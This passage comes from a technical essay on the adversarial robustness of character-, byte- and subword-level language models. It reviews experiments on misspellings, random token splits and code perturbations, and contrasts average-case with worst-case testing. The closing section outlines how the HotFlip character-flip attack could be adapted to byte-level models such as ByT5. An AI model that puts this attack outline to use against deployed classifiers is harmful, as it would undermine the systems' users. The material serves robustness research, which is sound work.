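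Training on damaged text also helps word-level models. After Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the word-level film-review classifier on unknown spellings, the attack that misspells one word per sentence succeeded 9.2% of the time, down from 22.1%. A word-level model's vocabulary has no dense space of misspellings, so the dense-space argument can't explain the original weakness or the improvement.

Models that read subword tokens show the same pattern. The Llama model in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* lost 29.8% of its accuracy when its input was split into tokens at random. Fine-tuning on varied splits prevented most of that loss without changing the model's architecture or accuracy on standard splits.

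The two explanations are compatible, since reading letters gives an attacker an enormous number of distinct inputs to try, and training determines what the model does with them. The evidence for the training explanation is much stronger because it comes from experiments that changed the training and measured the result. The evidence for density consists mainly of eight chosen words. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't show the nearest neighbours after adversarial training, so it is unclear whether "loral" moved back towards "local" or whether the later layers learned to give less weight to strange words.

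### Byte-level models and ordinary noise

Several newer language models again read text without a tokenizer. ByT5 (2021) reads bytes, with one byte for each unaccented English letter and two or more for most other characters. CANINE, released the same year, reads characters. Both use transformers instead of the CharCNN-LSTM's convolutions and recurrent layers.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest modern relative of the CharCNN-LSTM. The model splits text at spaces, and a small transformer turns the bytes of each word into one list of numbers. A much larger transformer reads these lists in order, and another small one writes the next word byte by byte. In the largest version, the part that reads letters has 55 million parameters and the part that reads words has 9.2 billion.

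Neitemeier and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with subword models trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. They shuffled, randomised or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of a set of multiple-choice questions, or put the whole question in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy under every kind of change and at every model size they tested. With capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy. In one example, the hierarchical model continued "The quick brwon" with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", while the subword model wrote something about the 1980s.

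The hierarchical model is further evidence that density alone doesn't explain the fragility. It also computes a separate representation for every string, so the first three steps of Ebrahimi's argument apply to it as much as to the CharCNN-LSTM. Yet it handles random misspellings better than a model with a fixed vocabulary. Both models in that comparison had the same training text, so the text alone can't explain the difference. Reading letters seems to be an advantage here, probably because one wrong letter leaves the rest of the word's input unchanged.

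A second comparison used computer code. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven billion parameters to write programs. One read tokens and one read bytes. Two others read bytes when in use but learned mostly from compressed text, which an ordinary tokenizer or a small neural network had shortened. Only 10% of their training samples were raw bytes.

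The test changed each programming problem in ways that kept its meaning. Some versions renamed functions, while others altered spacing and indentation, rewrote the syntax, or paraphrased the description. For each kind of change, a model got credit only if it solved all five versions of a problem. The table gives the average over the four kinds of change.

| Model | Original problems solved | All five versions solved | Share kept |
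|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Reads bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% | **71%** |
| Trained mostly on tokens, reads bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |
| Trained mostly on neural codes, reads bytes | 30.5% | **19.8%** | 65% |

The byte model did worse than the token model on the original problems but better on the altered ones. The third row is especially encouraging for byte-level reading, since the model there matched the token model on the original problems and still did better on the altered ones.

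The result provides little evidence about misspellings, though. The largest gap came from changes to spacing and indentation, which barely affected the models that read bytes. Renaming a function or paraphrasing a description is also very different from changing a letter. And the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the difference between 18.7% and 14.9% is about six problems.

The neural codes in the last row are relevant to the dense-space argument because the compressor often gave the same code to strings that differed only in small details, such as spaces or line breaks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this taught the model to ignore such details. If so, it is a mild version of how the perfect spelling corrector gives different strings the same representation. However, the advantage over the third row is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

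Very small byte-level models have provided less useful evidence. Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, tested five with about 100 million parameters each, including a Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into patches of varying length. The models had to choose the right ending for a passage from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 28.80% on clean text and 28.98% with characters deleted. Its accuracy on clean text was already too close to chance to fall much, and the experiment had no subword model for comparison.

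### Why these tests don't measure the worst case

All these experiments use changes made without regard to the model's weaknesses, so they measure average robustness, as the random typos of 2017 did. A model that is more robust than another on average can be less robust in the worst case.

Two hypothetical models are right on every clean text. In every text, 1% of the possible flips cause model A to make an error. In half of the texts, 10% of the possible flips cause model B to make an error, and in the other half, none do. The table shows how often each model keeps the right answer.

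| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random flip | **99%** | 95% |
| Worst of five random flips | **95%** | 80% |
| Worst of all possible flips | 0% | **50%** |

Model A looks safer in both random tests, although an attacker can fool it on every text. Taking the worst of five versions, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a stricter test than taking one, but far less strict than searching thousands of flips. The news classifier resembled model A. It withstood nearly all random edits but failed under almost every guided attack.

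Experiments on varied token splits found a similar gap in 2026. A training method called StochasTok made models robust to random splits, but their accuracy dropped significantly when a search chose the worst split. Training on random changes can therefore leave weaknesses that only an attack reveals. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* identifies two flaws in StochasTok, which produces some splits more often than others and can't produce certain splits at all. Two methods that sample the possible splits more evenly held up better against the search.

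### The attack that is missing

A brief search found no published white-box character attack on ByT5 or CANINE, though one may exist. Liu and colleagues attacked transformers, but ones that read subword tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say character attacks have received less attention than token attacks because they can't easily use gradients and because people think they are easy to defend against. The first reason doesn't apply to a model that reads bytes.

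HotFlip's original formula needs almost no change for such a model. A text of 200 unaccented English characters has 200 bytes. If the attacker uses only the 95 printable characters that take a single byte, there are 200 × 94 = 18,800 flips to score, about a third more than in the earlier example with an alphabet of 70.

Many byte values are not valid characters on their own, so the attacker would have to exclude them. Changing "u" to "ü" replaces one byte with two, which shifts every later byte and turns a single character flip into a long chain of byte flips.

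In models that group bytes, an edit can also move the boundaries between groups. The gradient doesn't account for this, just as it doesn't account for a tokenizer splitting a word differently. The model of Neitemeier and colleagues mostly avoids the problem because its boundaries are spaces, so changing one letter to another doesn't move them. It also processes each word's letters separately, as the CharCNN-LSTM does. It is therefore the most natural modern model for repeating the 2017 experiment, including the neighbour table.
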